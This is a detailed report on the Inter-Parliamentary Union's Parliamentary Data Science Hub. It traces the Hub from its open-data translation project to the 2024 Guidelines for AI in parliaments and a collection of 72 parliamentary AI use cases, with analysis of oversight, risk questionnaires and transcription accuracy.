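# The Parliamentary Data Science Hub of the Inter-Parliamentary Union and its work on AI

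## Origins of the Hub: a shared database of laws, 2018–2023

The Parliamentary Data Science Hub is an international network of parliamentary staff who work with data and artificial intelligence (AI) in their own institutions. It is part of the Inter-Parliamentary Union (IPU), the global organization of national parliaments. Brazil's lower house, the Chamber of Deputies, coordinates it. The Hub led the drafting of the IPU's Guidelines for AI in parliaments, which came out in December 2024. It began in 2018 with a project to build a website where legislators could search the laws of many other countries in English.

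### The IPU and its hubs

The IPU was founded in 1889 and, by its own count, 184 of the world's 189 national parliaments belong to it. In 2018 it set up the Centre for Innovation in Parliament (CIP) to help parliaments share what they learn about digital tools. It launched the centre publicly that December at the World e-Parliament Conference, with the support of the parliaments of Brazil, Chile, Portugal and Zambia and of the European Parliament. According to the IPU's *Centre for Innovation in Parliament* page, the IPU manages a secretariat and a steering committee gives strategic advice, but the key activities take place in hubs. A hub is a network that one parliament hosts and others can join.

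Some hubs are regional, such as those hosted by the National Assembly of Zambia for Southern Africa, the Parliament of Kenya for East Africa, and the Chilean Chamber of Deputies for Spanish-speaking Latin America. Others are thematic and bring together parliaments from any region that are interested in one subject. The European Parliament hosts one on the governance of information technology, and Israel's Knesset launched one on transparency in February 2021. The IPU (2022) counted four hubs of each kind. Outside organizations can also co-host hubs. The International Parliament Engagement Network (IPEN), whose members include academics as well as parliamentary staff, says it co-hosted one on public engagement from May 2022 to September 2025.

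Hosts commit themselves through memoranda of understanding with the IPU, renewed from time to time. Brazil's Chamber signed one for 2021 and 2022, the IPU reported in March 2021. The European Parliament signed a new one on IT governance in November 2026, according to the *Inter-Parliamentary Cooperation* page of BGIPU, the IPU's British group.

Hubs have a good deal of autonomy but almost no power. A hub can call a meeting, run a survey or a webinar, collect examples and draft advice, but it cannot oblige a parliament to follow that advice. For example, the IPU's *About the Guidelines* says in its introduction that parliaments can adapt the Guidelines to their own circumstances, culture and resources. Any influence the Hub has therefore depends on what the officials who attend its meetings and read its documents manage to change in their own parliaments.

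The Hub deals with AI as a tool inside parliaments, for example to translate documents or sort bills. The IPU works separately on AI as a subject that parliaments legislate on and oversee. That work includes a monthly tracker of parliaments' work on AI policy and a series of webinars, which Digital Watch's *IPU webinar explores parliamentary action on AI* describes. In July 2026, the IPU (2026) also brought a parliamentary perspective to three United Nations meetings on AI and digital policy in Geneva. The two areas overlap in places, since a member of parliament who has used an AI system at work may well regulate such systems differently. But the Hub writes for the people who run parliaments, and its members are mostly IT managers and other officials.

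### How the Open Data Cloud was meant to work

The Hub's first project was the Inter-Parliamentary Open Data Cloud, and the Hub itself originally went by that name. The project addressed a common problem in drafting laws. Another country has probably already legislated on the same subject, but its law is on a website in another language and in its own format. On its old website, the IPU Open Data Hub said a solution would benefit members of parliament proposing new bills and researchers comparing legislation.

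Each participating parliament hosts and manages its own bills and laws as open data, meaning machine-readable data that anyone may reuse. All participants organize their data using a shared model, so software can match equivalent fields in, for example, the Estonian and Brazilian records. Machine-learning software then translates the texts from their original languages into English. Users can search the translations by subject on a single page and get bills and laws from every participating parliament. The Hub also planned to build dashboards for quick access to particular topics and to offer the pooled data to the public for reuse.

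Brazil's Chamber had reasons to want a shared database. It had run an online service for its data since 2006, at first for registered users only. Parliaments had invested heavily in open data, but few people used it, according to the IPU's *Open data availability is not enough* (2019), and the Chamber had resorted to a marketing strategy to find more users for its own. A search page shared with other legislatures would presumably have brought some. The Chamber also had experience with AI, which it first used in 2013, according to a foreword to the Guidelines by its director general, Celso de Barros Correia Neto. Correia Neto gives two motives for the Hub's later work on AI: the Chamber had learned from years of practice that AI needs coordination among many stakeholders, and shared guidance might narrow the technological gap between legislatures. Because the foreword dates from 2024, it is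 better evidence for why the Hub turned to AI than for why Brazil offered to host it in 2018.

### From Brasília to a proof of concept

In December 2018 the Chamber began improving its automated translation tool by training the algorithm on a dataset. The IPU reported this in March 2019, in the first issue of its quarterly bulletin, the *Innovation Tracker*. The Chamber worked with open data experts from what the project called "G1" parliaments, those that already produced and published open data. Other parliaments could not yet take part because the Cloud had none of their data to translate.

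The partners met in Brasília from 27 to 31 May 2019. IT, communications and research staff came from the parliaments of Canada, Chile, Estonia, Finland, Israel, South Africa, Spain and Ukraine, and from the European Parliament and the Pan-African Parliament. According to the IPU, they agreed on the concept of the Cloud, on technical definitions for exchanging data with it, and on milestones towards a first working prototype. They also agreed to restructure the hub and rename it the Open Data Hub. The Cloud would remain its main project, but the hub could now take on others that promoted open data.

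In the autumn of 2019, the IPU said the prototype would cover the parliaments of Brazil, Canada, Estonia, Israel and South Africa, as well as the European Parliament. The proof of concept that the Hub published that December included Spain but not Israel or South Africa, bringing the total to five. The IPU gave no reason for the change.

The IPU said the result showed that users could search English translations of legislative documents from five parliaments. This was a real but modest result, because Canada and the European Parliament already publish their legislation in English, so the hard part, translation, was needed only for Portuguese, Estonian and Spanish. The announcement gives no figures for the accuracy of the translations, the number of documents or the number of people who tried the site. Accuracy matters because if the software mistranslates a legal term, a search for the correct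 English word will miss the law, and the user has no way of noticing.

The Hub next planned to recruit more parliaments at a meeting in Ottawa from 16 to 19 March 2020 (a later bulletin gives the date as May), but the COVID-19 pandemic prevented it. The IPU reported that by late 2020 the Hub had cut its plans for the Cloud to two items. These were a virtual meeting in March 2021 to settle remaining technical definitions and draw up a new schedule, and a set of videos to persuade parliaments outside the G1 group to contribute, with versions for managers, technical staff and users. In March 2021 the Hub was still preparing the videos, and the European Parliament was to help translate them into French and Spanish.

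The IPU does not seem to have published any later results from the project or announced a finished service, a wider trial or an end to the work. Its web page on the Hub still describes the Cloud as the main current project and promises the dashboards, probably because nobody has updated the page, not because development continues. The pandemic explains the delay in 2020 but perhaps not the whole outcome. The Cloud could offer parliaments nothing until they published their laws as open data in a common structure, and the Hub's surveys soon showed that few had done even part of this.

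### Surveys and webinars

The Hub first surveyed open data in parliaments in 2021. The IPU called the survey the first-ever picture of what parliaments had done to publish their data. A second survey followed in October 2022. Patricia Gomes Rêgo de Almeida, an IT manager at the Brazilian Chamber who coordinated the Hub at the time, presented the findings at a webinar on 24 October.

The IPU's *The state of open data in parliaments in 2022* (2022) reports that 29 chambers published open data on a dedicated portal or microsite. A chamber is one house of a parliament, so a country with two houses can appear twice. The IPU counts 271 chambers today, which would put the share at about 11 per cent. The share of chambers with some open data is probably higher, because some use their government's general data repository instead, and a survey can miss chambers that do not reply.

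The 29 parliaments also differed widely in what they offered. The most limited collection in the survey held only members' attendance records, while the most extensive included bills, members' voting and financial records, committee reports, records of plenary sittings, and written questions with their answers. Attendance records are of no use to a search engine for laws, so fewer than 29 parliaments must have been ready to join the Cloud.

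The Hub drew four good practices from the answers. Parliaments should make data easy to obtain, preferably as a download. They should publish a broad range of data in formats that computers can read, such as XML or CSV. They should run open data as a service in its own right, and they should help outsiders understand the data with glossaries, tutorials and worked examples. The Hub also recommended that each parliament name one person to handle requests and ensure that new IT systems take open data into account from the start. This advice is sensible and much easier to deliver than a multilingual database. The Hub would later take a similar approach to AI, asking parliaments what they were doing and turning the answers into guidance for others.

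Alongside the surveys, the Hub ran a webinar series called *Transforming Parliaments* with the European Parliament's IT Governance Hub. The 2022 sessions covered cloud computing, digital tools for lawmaking and archiving, and open data. They regularly drew 50 to 60 people, including senior IT staff, according to the IPU. In early 2021, the Hub was among the hubs that helped run four focus groups on how parliaments had coped with the pandemic. More than 40 parliaments took part, according to the IPU's *Activity update* (2021).

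### The change of name

In 2023 the focus of the webinars moved from publishing data to using it. One session, advertised on AGORA's *Transforming Parliaments* page, was about how data could support everyone involved in making a law. Another, on 18 September 2023, covered digital services for members, and the Geneva Internet Platform's *Transforming Parliaments* (2023) notice still lists the "Open data hub" as an organizer. In 2024 the IPU wrote about the "Parliamentary Data Science hub" and its plan to draft guidelines together, so the Hub took its present name between autumn 2023 and some point in 2024.

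The IPU's website does not show exactly when the name changed, because it now uses the new name for older items too, including the March 2019 bulletin. The IPU does not appear to have explained the change. The most likely reason is that the old name no longer fitted. "Open data" describes what a parliament publishes for outsiders, while "data science" also covers what its staff do with data internally, which by 2024 increasingly meant AI.

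### Who runs the Hub and who takes part

The Brazilian Chamber has hosted the Hub throughout, and the IPU's *Brazil* page names the Chamber as its coordinator under the new name too. It is less clear which person has held the post of coordinator. ParlAmericas' *3rd Meeting of the Parliamentary Staff Network on Open Parliament* (2021), the programme of an event for legislatures in the Americas, lists Almeida as coordinator in March 2021, as do the 2022 survey results. An undated interview, the IPU's *Expert perspectives on AI in parliament*, gives Almeida the same role after the change of name. But Correia Neto signed the foreword to the Guidelines as coordinator in 2024, while Almeida was one of their three editors. Perhaps the director general held the title and Almeida did the daily work, or the post changed hands. The IPU's *Implementing AI in parliaments* (2026), the summary of the Hub's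 meeting in Rome in May 2026, lists the Brazilian Chamber among the organizers but names no coordinator, and it is not clear who holds the post now.

Participation appears to have grown, although the figures are not directly comparable. Twelve parliaments belonged to the Hub, according to text on its old website that must date from after December 2019 because it mentions the finished proof of concept. Representatives of 17 parliaments came to the Hub's meeting in The Hague in June 2025, according to the IPU, and senior officials from 23 attended in Rome. These last two figures count attendance, which can differ from membership because a parliament may attend once out of curiosity or a member may lack the budget to travel.

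The Hub has some form of membership, since the IPU announced a "members-only" webinar for March 2026 with speakers from Austria, Brazil, Canada and Italy. There seems to be no current public list of members. The IPU's page on the Hub doesn't include one, and neither does the summary of the Rome meeting, which describes the Hub as "a group of advanced parliaments".

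## Writing the Guidelines for AI in parliaments, 2023–2024

The Hub turned from open data to AI while parliamentary officials were working out how to respond to ChatGPT, which OpenAI had released in November 2022. In October 2023 the CIP held an online event on AI in legislative processes, and the IPU later summarized two of the talks. Christopher Henry of Canada's House of Commons said that stenographers and transcribers had become hard to find, train and keep, while pressure was growing for faster, better services. Carlo Marchetti of the Italian Senate recommended building prototypes with universities, provided that the parliament then takes over the technology and stays fully responsible for it.

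The IPU estimated that only 20 to 30 parliaments were leading the work on AI. The CIP and the Hub spent the next 14 months writing advice for the others, first a short brief and then a very long set of guidelines.

### The issue brief and the meeting in Brasília

The CIP wrote the brief, *Using generative AI in parliaments* (2024), and presented it to the Association of Secretaries General of Parliaments in March 2024. Generative AI is AI that produces text, images or sound on request. The IPU's page for the brief encourages parliaments to start experimenting in a safe "lab environment" before using the results more widely. They could begin, for example, with summaries of texts and records of debates. The page also advises them to be extremely cautious about putting generative AI into core legislative systems until they have great confidence in the technology and strong rules for governing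 it.

The IPU's announcement, *AI-powered parliament* (2024), gave producing records of debates as an example of a low-risk task. That is debatable, because members and journalists rely on the official record to establish what a minister promised, and a fluent but wrong sentence is harder to spot than a gap. The CIP partly addressed this concern by advising parliaments to compare the software's output carefully with what their staff already produce.

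In April 2024 the Brazilian Chamber, as host of the Hub, brought experts from parliaments and the IPU to Brasília to outline a fuller text. IT specialists from Angola's National Assembly attended, and the Angolan technology news site Menos Fios reported that participants discussed practice in the Brazilian, European, Italian and Norwegian parliaments and set up three working groups to write a global guide. Each group may have written one of the finished text's three parts, but the IPU doesn't seem to have published how they divided the work. The plan was to launch the guide at the World e-Parliament Conference in November 2024. The IPU published it in December.

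The Guidelines repeat the brief's advice almost word for word, with one change. The brief's warning about core legislative systems applied to generative AI, but in the IPU's *Risks and challenges for parliaments*, one of the chapters of the Guidelines, it applies to AI in general. Read literally, the broader warning would cover much older and simpler software, and it seems at odds with another chapter that suggests using AI to match amendments to bills. The change looks more like loose editing than a change of policy.

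### The resolution of October 2024

The IPU's member parliaments took their own position on AI between the outline and the publication of the Guidelines. On 17 October 2024, their Assembly in Geneva unanimously adopted *The impact of artificial intelligence on democracy, human rights and the rule of law* (2024). Michelle Rempel Garner of Canada and Neema Lugangira of Tanzania presented their draft to more than 650 parliamentarians from 135 parliaments, according to the Canadian Group of the IPU (2024).

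Most of the resolution's 25 points concern laws and public policy on subjects such as deepfake intimate images, surveillance and the labour market. Point 14, the closest to the Hub's work, calls on parliaments to strengthen their own capacity through training for members and staff, specialized bodies, and platforms for sharing good practices on AI. The resolution mentions neither the Guidelines nor the Hub.

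Martin Chungong, the IPU's secretary general, writes in a foreword that the Guidelines build on the resolution, but the experts in Brasília had outlined them six months before the vote. The resolution probably did more for the project's standing than for its content. Officials wrote the Guidelines, whereas elected members voted for the resolution. In an April 2026 motion, *Advancing parliamentary action on artificial intelligence*, an IPU committee described that vote as a comprehensive mandate for both parliaments and the IPU.

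### Who wrote the Guidelines

The IPU's *Guidelines for AI in parliaments* (2024) had three editors: Almeida of the Brazilian Chamber, Ludovic Delépine of the European Parliament and Andy Williamson of the CIP. The editors are also among the 26 listed contributors, who came from 12 parliaments or chambers and the IPU. Six contributors worked for the Brazilian Chamber, twice as many as for any other institution. Of the 12 parliaments or chambers, seven are in Europe, three in the Americas, two in Africa (Angola and South Africa) and none in Asia or the Pacific.

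The IPU promoted the project as "written by parliaments, for parliaments". This is fair in that Williamson is the only contributor from outside a parliament, but the parliamentary contributors appear to be staff rather than elected members, who are one of the text's three intended audiences.

The IPU has described the Hub's role in different ways. Its *Innovation Tracker* called the Guidelines an initiative by the Hub. *Artificial intelligence* (July 2024), also from the IPU, called them a project led by the CIP, and in December the IPU announced that the CIP had published them "in partnership with" the Hub. The credits suggest that each description is partly right. The Hub's host convened the first meeting and supplied an editor, the most contributors and both graphic designers. The CIP supplied an editor and three of the five reviewers. The other two reviewers were Almeida and Delépine,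 so the credits name no reviewer from outside the editorial team and the CIP.

The European Parliament's IT Governance Hub also took part, and the acknowledgements thank contributors on behalf of it, the Hub and the CIP. The list gives each contributor's parliament but not their hub, so the IT Governance Hub's share of the work is hard to measure. Its influence is clearest in the chapter on choosing projects, where the only further reading is the IT Governance Hub's own work on IT governance. The Hub was central to starting and outlining the Guidelines, but it shared the editing with the European Parliament and the CIP.

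### What the text contains

The Guidelines run to more than 170 pages and have 14 chapters, each a separate guideline, in three groups. Four chapters on key concepts explain what AI can do for a parliament, what can go wrong, which outside standards may apply and how parliaments can cooperate. Five on strategy deal with governance, risks and biases, ethics, the introduction of AI products and staff training. The last five, on planning and implementation, cover project management, data, security, risk and systems development. The drafters marked each chapter for one or more of three audiences: members of parliament, senior managers, and the staff who carry out AI projects.

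The chapter on ethics has eight principles: privacy; transparency; accountability; fairness and non-discrimination; robustness and safety; human autonomy and oversight; societal and environmental well-being; and intellectual property. Much of this would suit any public body. The chapters on strategy also contain shrewd practical advice. For example, the IPU's *Strategic actions towards AI governance* recommends against outright bans on generative AI, because staff may then use it on their own devices. The guidelines call this unapproved use "shadow AI", and an institution can't check or secure tools it doesn't know about.

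**Choosing projects.** The IPU text describes a method called STEP, short for segmentation, transition, education and performance evaluation. Segmentation means dividing work into tasks and sorting them into those that AI cannot or should not do, those where it can help staff, and those it can do by itself. Staff lead this stage because they know the work. In the transition stage, managers decide how to use the time saved. They can redeploy it to other functions, use AI to support tasks that more senior people used to do, or let staff go deeper into their subject. Education covers skills such as writing good prompts and judging whether an output is valid. Performance evaluation covers the systems and the training, and managers also revise the targets in staff's annual reviews.

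The Guidelines call the first of the three transition options "job elimination", although they define it as moving resources elsewhere in parliament. The term may make staff less willing to suggest their own tasks for automation, which is a problem because the method depends on their candour.

STEP produces a list of candidate tasks. Managers can use seven criteria to choose among the resulting projects: fit with the parliament's strategy, measurable impact, whether AI would assist people or replace a manual process, whether the problem suits AI at all, the available data, the available skills and technology, and ethics. The Guidelines favour projects that assist people over those that only automate.

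The Guidelines describe three models of human oversight of AI. With a human in the loop, a person mediates every decision the system makes. With a human on the loop, people can intervene during the system's development and monitor it once it is running. A human in command also considers the system's wider economic, social, legal and ethical effects, and may ask the public for feedback. Under the Guidelines, parliaments choose a model according to the risks of each system. They should also set measurable criteria for acceptable behaviour and give a specific person or body the authority to withdraw a system that fails to meet them.

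When the IPU announced the brief for the Guidelines, it wanted humans in the loop "at all stages". The Guidelines are looser, accepting that this is not always desirable or feasible, particularly for systems that process large volumes of data. The change is realistic, but it makes the quality of the monitoring more important. The Guidelines describe automation bias, people's tendency to trust an algorithm's conclusions over human analysis, but not in the section on oversight. It matters most there, because a reviewer who approves everything provides no oversight.

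**Assessing risk.** The Guidelines include three sample questionnaires for successive stages of a project:

- Business managers and the IT unit complete the first, with 14 questions, when they propose a project. The governance body uses the answers to decide whether to authorize it.
- The development team and business staff complete the second, with 19 questions, while building the system. If they work in short cycles, they review the answers for every new version and can suspend or cancel the project.
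- Business and IT staff complete the third, with five questions, once the system is in use.

The parliament then ranks the risks and decides how to treat each one. It can avoid the risk by dropping the activity, reduce it, transfer it to a third party such as an insurer, or accept it. The guidelines refer to a "risk score" from the second and third questionnaires, but the samples contain no points or weights, so each parliament must create its own scoring. The third questionnaire also seems thin, given that a system may be in use for years after a few months of development.

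### An illustration: summarizing public submissions

The IPU text suggests analysing public submissions as one use of AI. Suppose a committee asks the public about a housing bill and receives 8,000 replies, and its staff want a tool to summarize them.

They would start with segmentation. They might let software group the submissions by theme on its own and draft a summary of each theme for an official to correct, but give it no part in deciding how much weight an argument deserves. The project does well on most of the seven criteria. The data exist, the time saved is easy to measure, and the tool would help staff with work they struggle to finish.

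In the first questionnaire, the staff would have to consider whether the project could harm anyone. Summaries tend to favour what is common, so it could harm people who write in a minority language or make a good argument that nobody else makes. The staff would also have to consider personal data, since the submissions would be full of details about people's rent, illnesses and landlords. They would need approval from the parliament's data protection officer and would have to anonymize the texts before giving them to a generative system. If sending the texts to an outside company still seemed too risky, the parliament could run an open-source model on its own computers.

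The second questionnaire includes a question about which hallucinations, or false statements the model makes up, the team should avoid. The worst hallucination here would be an argument that nobody submitted. The team could test for this in a lab environment, using an old inquiry that staff had already summarized by hand.

Oversight is harder because an official cannot compare every summary with all 8,000 submissions, or the tool would save no time. The checks must therefore rely on samples. If the tool misrepresented 1 per cent of the submissions, or 80 people's views, an official who checked 100 at random would find no errors more than a third of the time. The official would need to check about 300 to have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one. The Guidelines recommend more frequent checks for generative AI, but their advice on oversight does not suggest sample sizes or tolerable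 error rates. The committee would have to set these itself, and they would largely determine whether its oversight worked.

Once the tool was in use, the committee would label each summary with the tool's name and version and provide a digital channel for feedback. One question in the third questionnaire is whether anything has changed that the developers did not consider. An organized campaign that sent thousands of AI-written letters would be such a change, because the tool might mistake one lobby's view for a popular one. The official responsible could then withdraw the tool until the team had fixed the problem.

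### The WFD guidelines

The Westminster Foundation for Democracy (WFD), a British public body that supports democracy abroad, published guidelines with nearly the same title five months before the IPU published its own. A separate group wrote them, and they grew out of the *Guidelines on the Introduction and Use of Artificial Intelligence*, which a working group began at a conference in Brasília in April 2023, a year before the Hub met in the same city.

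Fitsilis, von Lucke and De Vrieze edited the WFD guidelines, *Guidelines for AI in Parliaments* (2024). The document lists 22 authors, including eight at universities and six at parliaments. The others worked for governments, companies and international organizations or as independent experts. No one appears on both the WFD and IPU lists, although both include staff from the Austrian parliament and the Spanish Senate.

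The 40 WFD guidelines are grouped into six sections, and each guideline covers why it matters, whether there are known examples and how to implement it. Three are about artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that could match people at most intellectual tasks, and were included "however improbable such a prospect might be". None of the IPU's 14 chapters is about it. The WFD guidelines are also intended for local and regional assemblies, and their main principles include assessing a system's impact on fundamental rights. The IPU's sample questionnaires cover privacy and discrimination but have no question on fundamental rights as such.

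The IPU text is stronger on process. Its STEP chapter is devoted to choosing among competing projects, which none of the six WFD sections is, and the IPU published the text with use cases from parliaments. Fitsilis and colleagues focus on restrictions and precautions in the WFD guidelines, though they add that they don't want to discourage parliaments from using AI, while the IPU's first recommendation is to start with small pilot projects. The WFD guidelines may be more useful to a parliament that is still debating what AI should be allowed to do, and the IPU's to one that already has a list of proposals.

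It is unclear whether the IPU's drafters used the earlier WFD guidelines. WFD finished them on 29 April 2024, the month of the Hub's meeting, and published them in July, early enough for the drafters to consult them. But the IPU chapter on outside standards does not list them. The drafters wrote there that more tailored international guidance for parliaments might become necessary, although the WFD guidelines had by then been available for months. The IPU (2024) did include them as an external resource in a concept note that December.

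### Are the Guidelines too long for small parliaments?

A parliament with three IT staff is unlikely to read all 170 pages of the IPU's Guidelines for AI in parliaments, let alone set up the ethics committee, risk management team and project office they describe. The Guidelines acknowledge that smaller parliaments may lack some of these roles.

The IPU also wrote a version of its *Guidelines for AI in Parliaments* for members, which is a few hundred words long. This version keeps five of the eight ethical principles, leaving out robustness and safety, societal and environmental well-being, and intellectual property. It also lists six responsibilities for members, such as overseeing how their parliament uses AI. Another short version, for senior managers, has five principles about running an organization, such as managing risk and allocating resources, and covers ethics mainly as one of seven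 responsibilities.

These summaries spare people who need to approve or question a project from reading the full guidelines. They are less useful to the person who has to carry it out, because they omit the STEP method and the questionnaires. They also don't solve the staffing problem in a very small parliament, where the same official might propose a system, assess its risks and monitor it afterwards, with nobody else to check the work. A small parliament could reasonably begin with the first questionnaire, which is less than two pages long, and a few rules of its own. The IPU later reported favourably on a "golden rules" approach, in which a parliament starts with 5 to 10 basic guidelines and develops them with experience.

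## Collecting use cases from parliaments, 2024–2025

While working on the Guidelines, the Hub also asked parliaments to describe AI systems they had or wanted. It asked for use cases, which set out how a system should work, rather than case studies of completed projects. The IPU's mid-2024 web page *Use cases for AI in parliaments* describes use cases as a way to connect the abstract potential of AI to the daily work of a parliament. A parliament can use one to plan a prototype without committing to a full system.

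Another, more practical reason for collecting use cases was probably that few parliaments had finished AI projects to write about in 2024, whereas staff can write a use case before any software exists. The drawback is that a use case contains no results. The IPU blurs the distinction between use cases and case studies at one point on its page, where it suggests that a parliament might base a small trial on "a case study on AI-driven document analysis".

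### The template

The template has ten fields. The first four are the objective, the actors (the people and systems involved), the prerequisites, and the scenario, which is a numbered list of steps in normal operation. The fifth, "alternate flows", covers departures from those steps, such as a wrong answer that a user has to correct. The other five are expected results, potential challenges, data requirements, integrations with other systems, and success metrics. Contributors could skip fields, and several left out the alternate flows.

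There is no field for whether the system exists, what it cost or how well it performed. The success metrics describe what to measure but include no results. Some contributors mentioned the status of their system anyway. For example, the European Parliament wrote that its tool for labelling documents by subject was in production and that staff had trained it on more than 3.2 million documents.

### From 47 entries to 72

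The IPU published the first 47 use cases between late May and 10 July 2024, then added 12 from Chile in September and six from Bahrain's two chambers in November. The December 2024 edition, which the IPU also issued in French as *Scénarios d'utilisation de l'IA dans les parlements* (2024), contained all 65. *Use cases for AI in parliaments* (2025), the January edition, added two from Canada's House of Commons and five from Brazil's Federal Senate. The IPU does not appear to have published any since, as there is no sign of an entry numbered above 072.

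The 72 entries come from 11 chambers in eight countries and from the European Parliament:

| Contributor | Classification | Drafting and amendments | Transcription and translation | Chatbots and user support | Public engagement | Cybersecurity and development | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italy, Senate | 4 | 7 | 4 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 20 |
| Italy, Chamber of Deputies | 3 | 4 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 12 |
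| Chile, Chamber of Deputies | 0 | 6 | 2 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 12 |
| Brazil, Chamber of Deputies | 1 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 6 |
| Brazil, Federal Senate | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 5 |
| Bahrain, Council of Representatives | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| European Parliament | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Finland | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Bahrain, Shura Council | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Estonia | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
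| Canada, House of Commons | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Israel | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| **Total** | **12** | **21** | **17** | **13** | **7** | **2** | **72** |

The largest category is drafting and amendments, but only five chambers contributed to it. Transcription and translation is a better guide to what parliaments have in common, since every contributor except the European Parliament has at least one entry in it. The categories are also a little loose, as the IPU put an Italian system for verbatim reports under drafting and an Estonian one for subtitles under chatbots.

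### A request for a bill in Brazil

Three of the Brazilian Chamber's entries cover consecutive stages of lawmaking. A member who wants a bill requiring delivery apps to insure their couriers might send a request to the Legislative Consultancy Department, whose experts draft bills.

In use case 019, software analyses the request and suggests up to three groups of experts who could handle it. This request might suit the groups for labour law, insurance or transport. A department staff member checks the suggestions and authorizes the transfer, unless the system gives one suggestion a score above 90 per cent, in which case it sends the request on automatically.

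The IPU's *Retrieval of relevant documents for the lawmaking expert handling an MP’s demand* (2024), use case 020, describes a system that starts working when an expert opens an MP's request. The system turns the request into a search query about its subject, and can add context such as relevant laws and the bills the request cites. The system then searches the Chamber's existing bills and earlier requests. The Chamber has to index these beforehand, for example by converting each text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, so that a search for "couriers" can also find a bill about "motorcycle delivery workers".

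The expert receives a list of at least 12 documents, with the most similar first, rates the relevance of each one, and can add documents that the system missed. The system stores these ratings and uses them to rank results for similar future requests. It doesn't write any of the bill, but the Chamber expects drafting to take less time when experts can see what their colleagues have already drafted.

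The Chamber proposed three measures of search quality. Suppose the archive holds 20 relevant documents and the search lists 12 results, nine of them relevant. Precision, the share of results that are relevant, is 75 per cent. Recall, the share of relevant documents that the system found, is 45 per cent, and could not exceed 60 per cent with a list of 12. R-precision avoids this limit because it measures precision over as many results as there are relevant documents, here 20. If 13 of the first 20 results were relevant, it would be 65 per cent.

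Recall matters most here, because an expert can discard an irrelevant bill in seconds but may never learn about a missing one. It is also the hardest to measure, because the experts' ratings cover only the documents that the system showed them and any they already knew about. Recall calculated from those ratings will therefore be too high. A fair test would need someone to search the archive thoroughly by other means for a sample of requests.

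Use case 021 applies after the bill has been introduced and members have proposed amendments. The system groups amendments with similar meanings and displays them as lists, word clouds or points in a three-dimensional space. Experts can change the number of groups or define their own. The success metrics are the amount of user feedback and visual inspection of the groups. Both are weak, because neither would reliably reveal that the system had grouped an amendment containing one crucial exception with others that lacked it. Such an error could go unnoticed until after the vote, whereas a misrouted request causes some delay but the experts who receive it will notice.

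### What is known about the Brazilian tools

Work on these use cases had begun before the Chamber submitted them in June 2024. Almeida's slides from March 2021, *Artificial Intelligence Brazilian Chamber of Deputies*, show software routing requests to 22 groups of experts and searching for similar studies and bills. The GitHub page for *Ulysses*, the Chamber's suite of AI tools, includes code for finding similar documents, expanding queries and saving users' ratings. The code for comparing documents dates from April 2024 or earlier.

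There is much less information about how well the tools work. According to an undated case study on Apolitical, a website for public servants, the department handles more than 20,000 requests a year, but nobody has measured or published any gains in efficiency or accuracy. The case study was written with the help of AI, which makes it a weaker source, but da Silva, Albuquerque and de Carvalho (2026), in *Inteligência Artificial e Ecossistema Jurídico*, also give no figures when they list document search among the tasks that Ulysses has improved. According to the case study, specialists review the routing suggestions before requests go out. Either the Chamber does not use the 90 per cent rule or the case study leaves it out.

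The Chamber has continued to expand Ulysses. In December 2025 it launched an institution-wide programme that, according to Apolitical, includes a chatbot on the Chamber's rules, staff access to commercial models, and tools that flag possible conflicts between a proposal and the constitution.

Transcription is the exception to the lack of data. Figueiredo (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Smart Transcriptions*, reports an average word error rate of 25 per cent, or about one error for every four words spoken. The rate ranged from 8 to 50 per cent depending on the type of meeting and other conditions. Figueiredo, who heads the department responsible for the official record, also warns of invented text and higher error rates for women's voices, so staff must review every transcript. Figueiredo still puts the productivity gain at about 20 per cent, despite staff cuts, but does not explain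 in the slides how the department calculated this.

### Human checks in Estonia and Chile

The Estonian parliament produces its verbatim records with a system called HANS. According to the IPU's *AI-powered verbatim records system (HANS)* (2024), the system records each sitting in 10-minute clips, converts them to text, identifies the speakers, and adds punctuation, agenda items and links to votes. Editors correct the draft before the system publishes it. For committee meetings, officials upload the audio, correct the text and prepare the minutes themselves. HANS was in use well before the Hub collected its use cases. When HANS was introduced, Ahto Saks, the administrative director of the parliament's chancellery, told estonia.ee that development had taken two years.

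The target for the draft is an error rate below 10 per cent. A 10-minute clip contains perhaps 1,300 words, so a draft that just met the target could leave an editor with almost 130 errors to find. Most would be harmless, but a missing "not" could reverse a minister's promise. If an editor overlooked it, anyone could still compare the text with the video, because HANS adds a time code to each speech. The use case includes no measure of the errors that remain in the published text after editing.

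Brazil's transcripts would fall far short of the Estonian target, yet the Chamber reports a gain. The two figures cover different languages and possibly different kinds of meeting, but they suggest that a parliament should measure editing time as well as accuracy before rejecting a tool.

Chile's Chamber of Deputies described a legal assistant in much less detail. The IPU's *Quorum rating assistant* (2024) describes a tool that lets a user enter a bill and suggests whether it needs a special quorum, and which type. The constitution requires larger majorities for some kinds of law, so the answer can decide whether a bill passes. If officials accepted a wrong suggestion, the chamber could pass a law with too small a majority, leaving it open to legal challenge, or reject a bill that had enough votes.

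The scenario consists of that single step. The Chilean Chamber wrote that the tool needs human validation "at all times", but it listed this under potential challenges and did not name anyone to do it. The same is true of the IPU's *Admissibility assistant* (2024), which helps users decide whether a bill is admissible. Its listed challenges include people delegating the whole task to the language model. An official who doubts a transcript can listen to the recording, but checking a legal classification means doing the legal analysis again. Officials are therefore more tempted to accept the answer from Chile's system, and its use case also gives less detail about who should check it. Both entries list integration into a production system as a prerequisite, so the assistants may not have been in regular use at the time.

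### How much the collection shows

The total of 72 does not measure adoption. The IPU wrote in mid-2024 that parliaments had approved, tried or prototyped some of the systems, while others were still ideas, and the template does not separate them. The total also depends on how finely each contributor divided its work. Chile's bill drafting assistant, for example, combines several tools, including the ones for quorum and admissibility, which also have their own entries. The two Italian chambers supplied 44 per cent of the collection. The Senate's 20 entries, all of which the IPU published on the same day, could mean that the Senate is unusually advanced or that its staff documented their plans thoroughly.

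A parliament's absence from the collection is weak evidence that it is not working on AI. Staff from the parliaments of Angola, Austria and South Africa and from the Spanish Senate contributed to the Guidelines, but none of these institutions submitted a use case. The German Bundestag is also missing, although it uses several AI systems.

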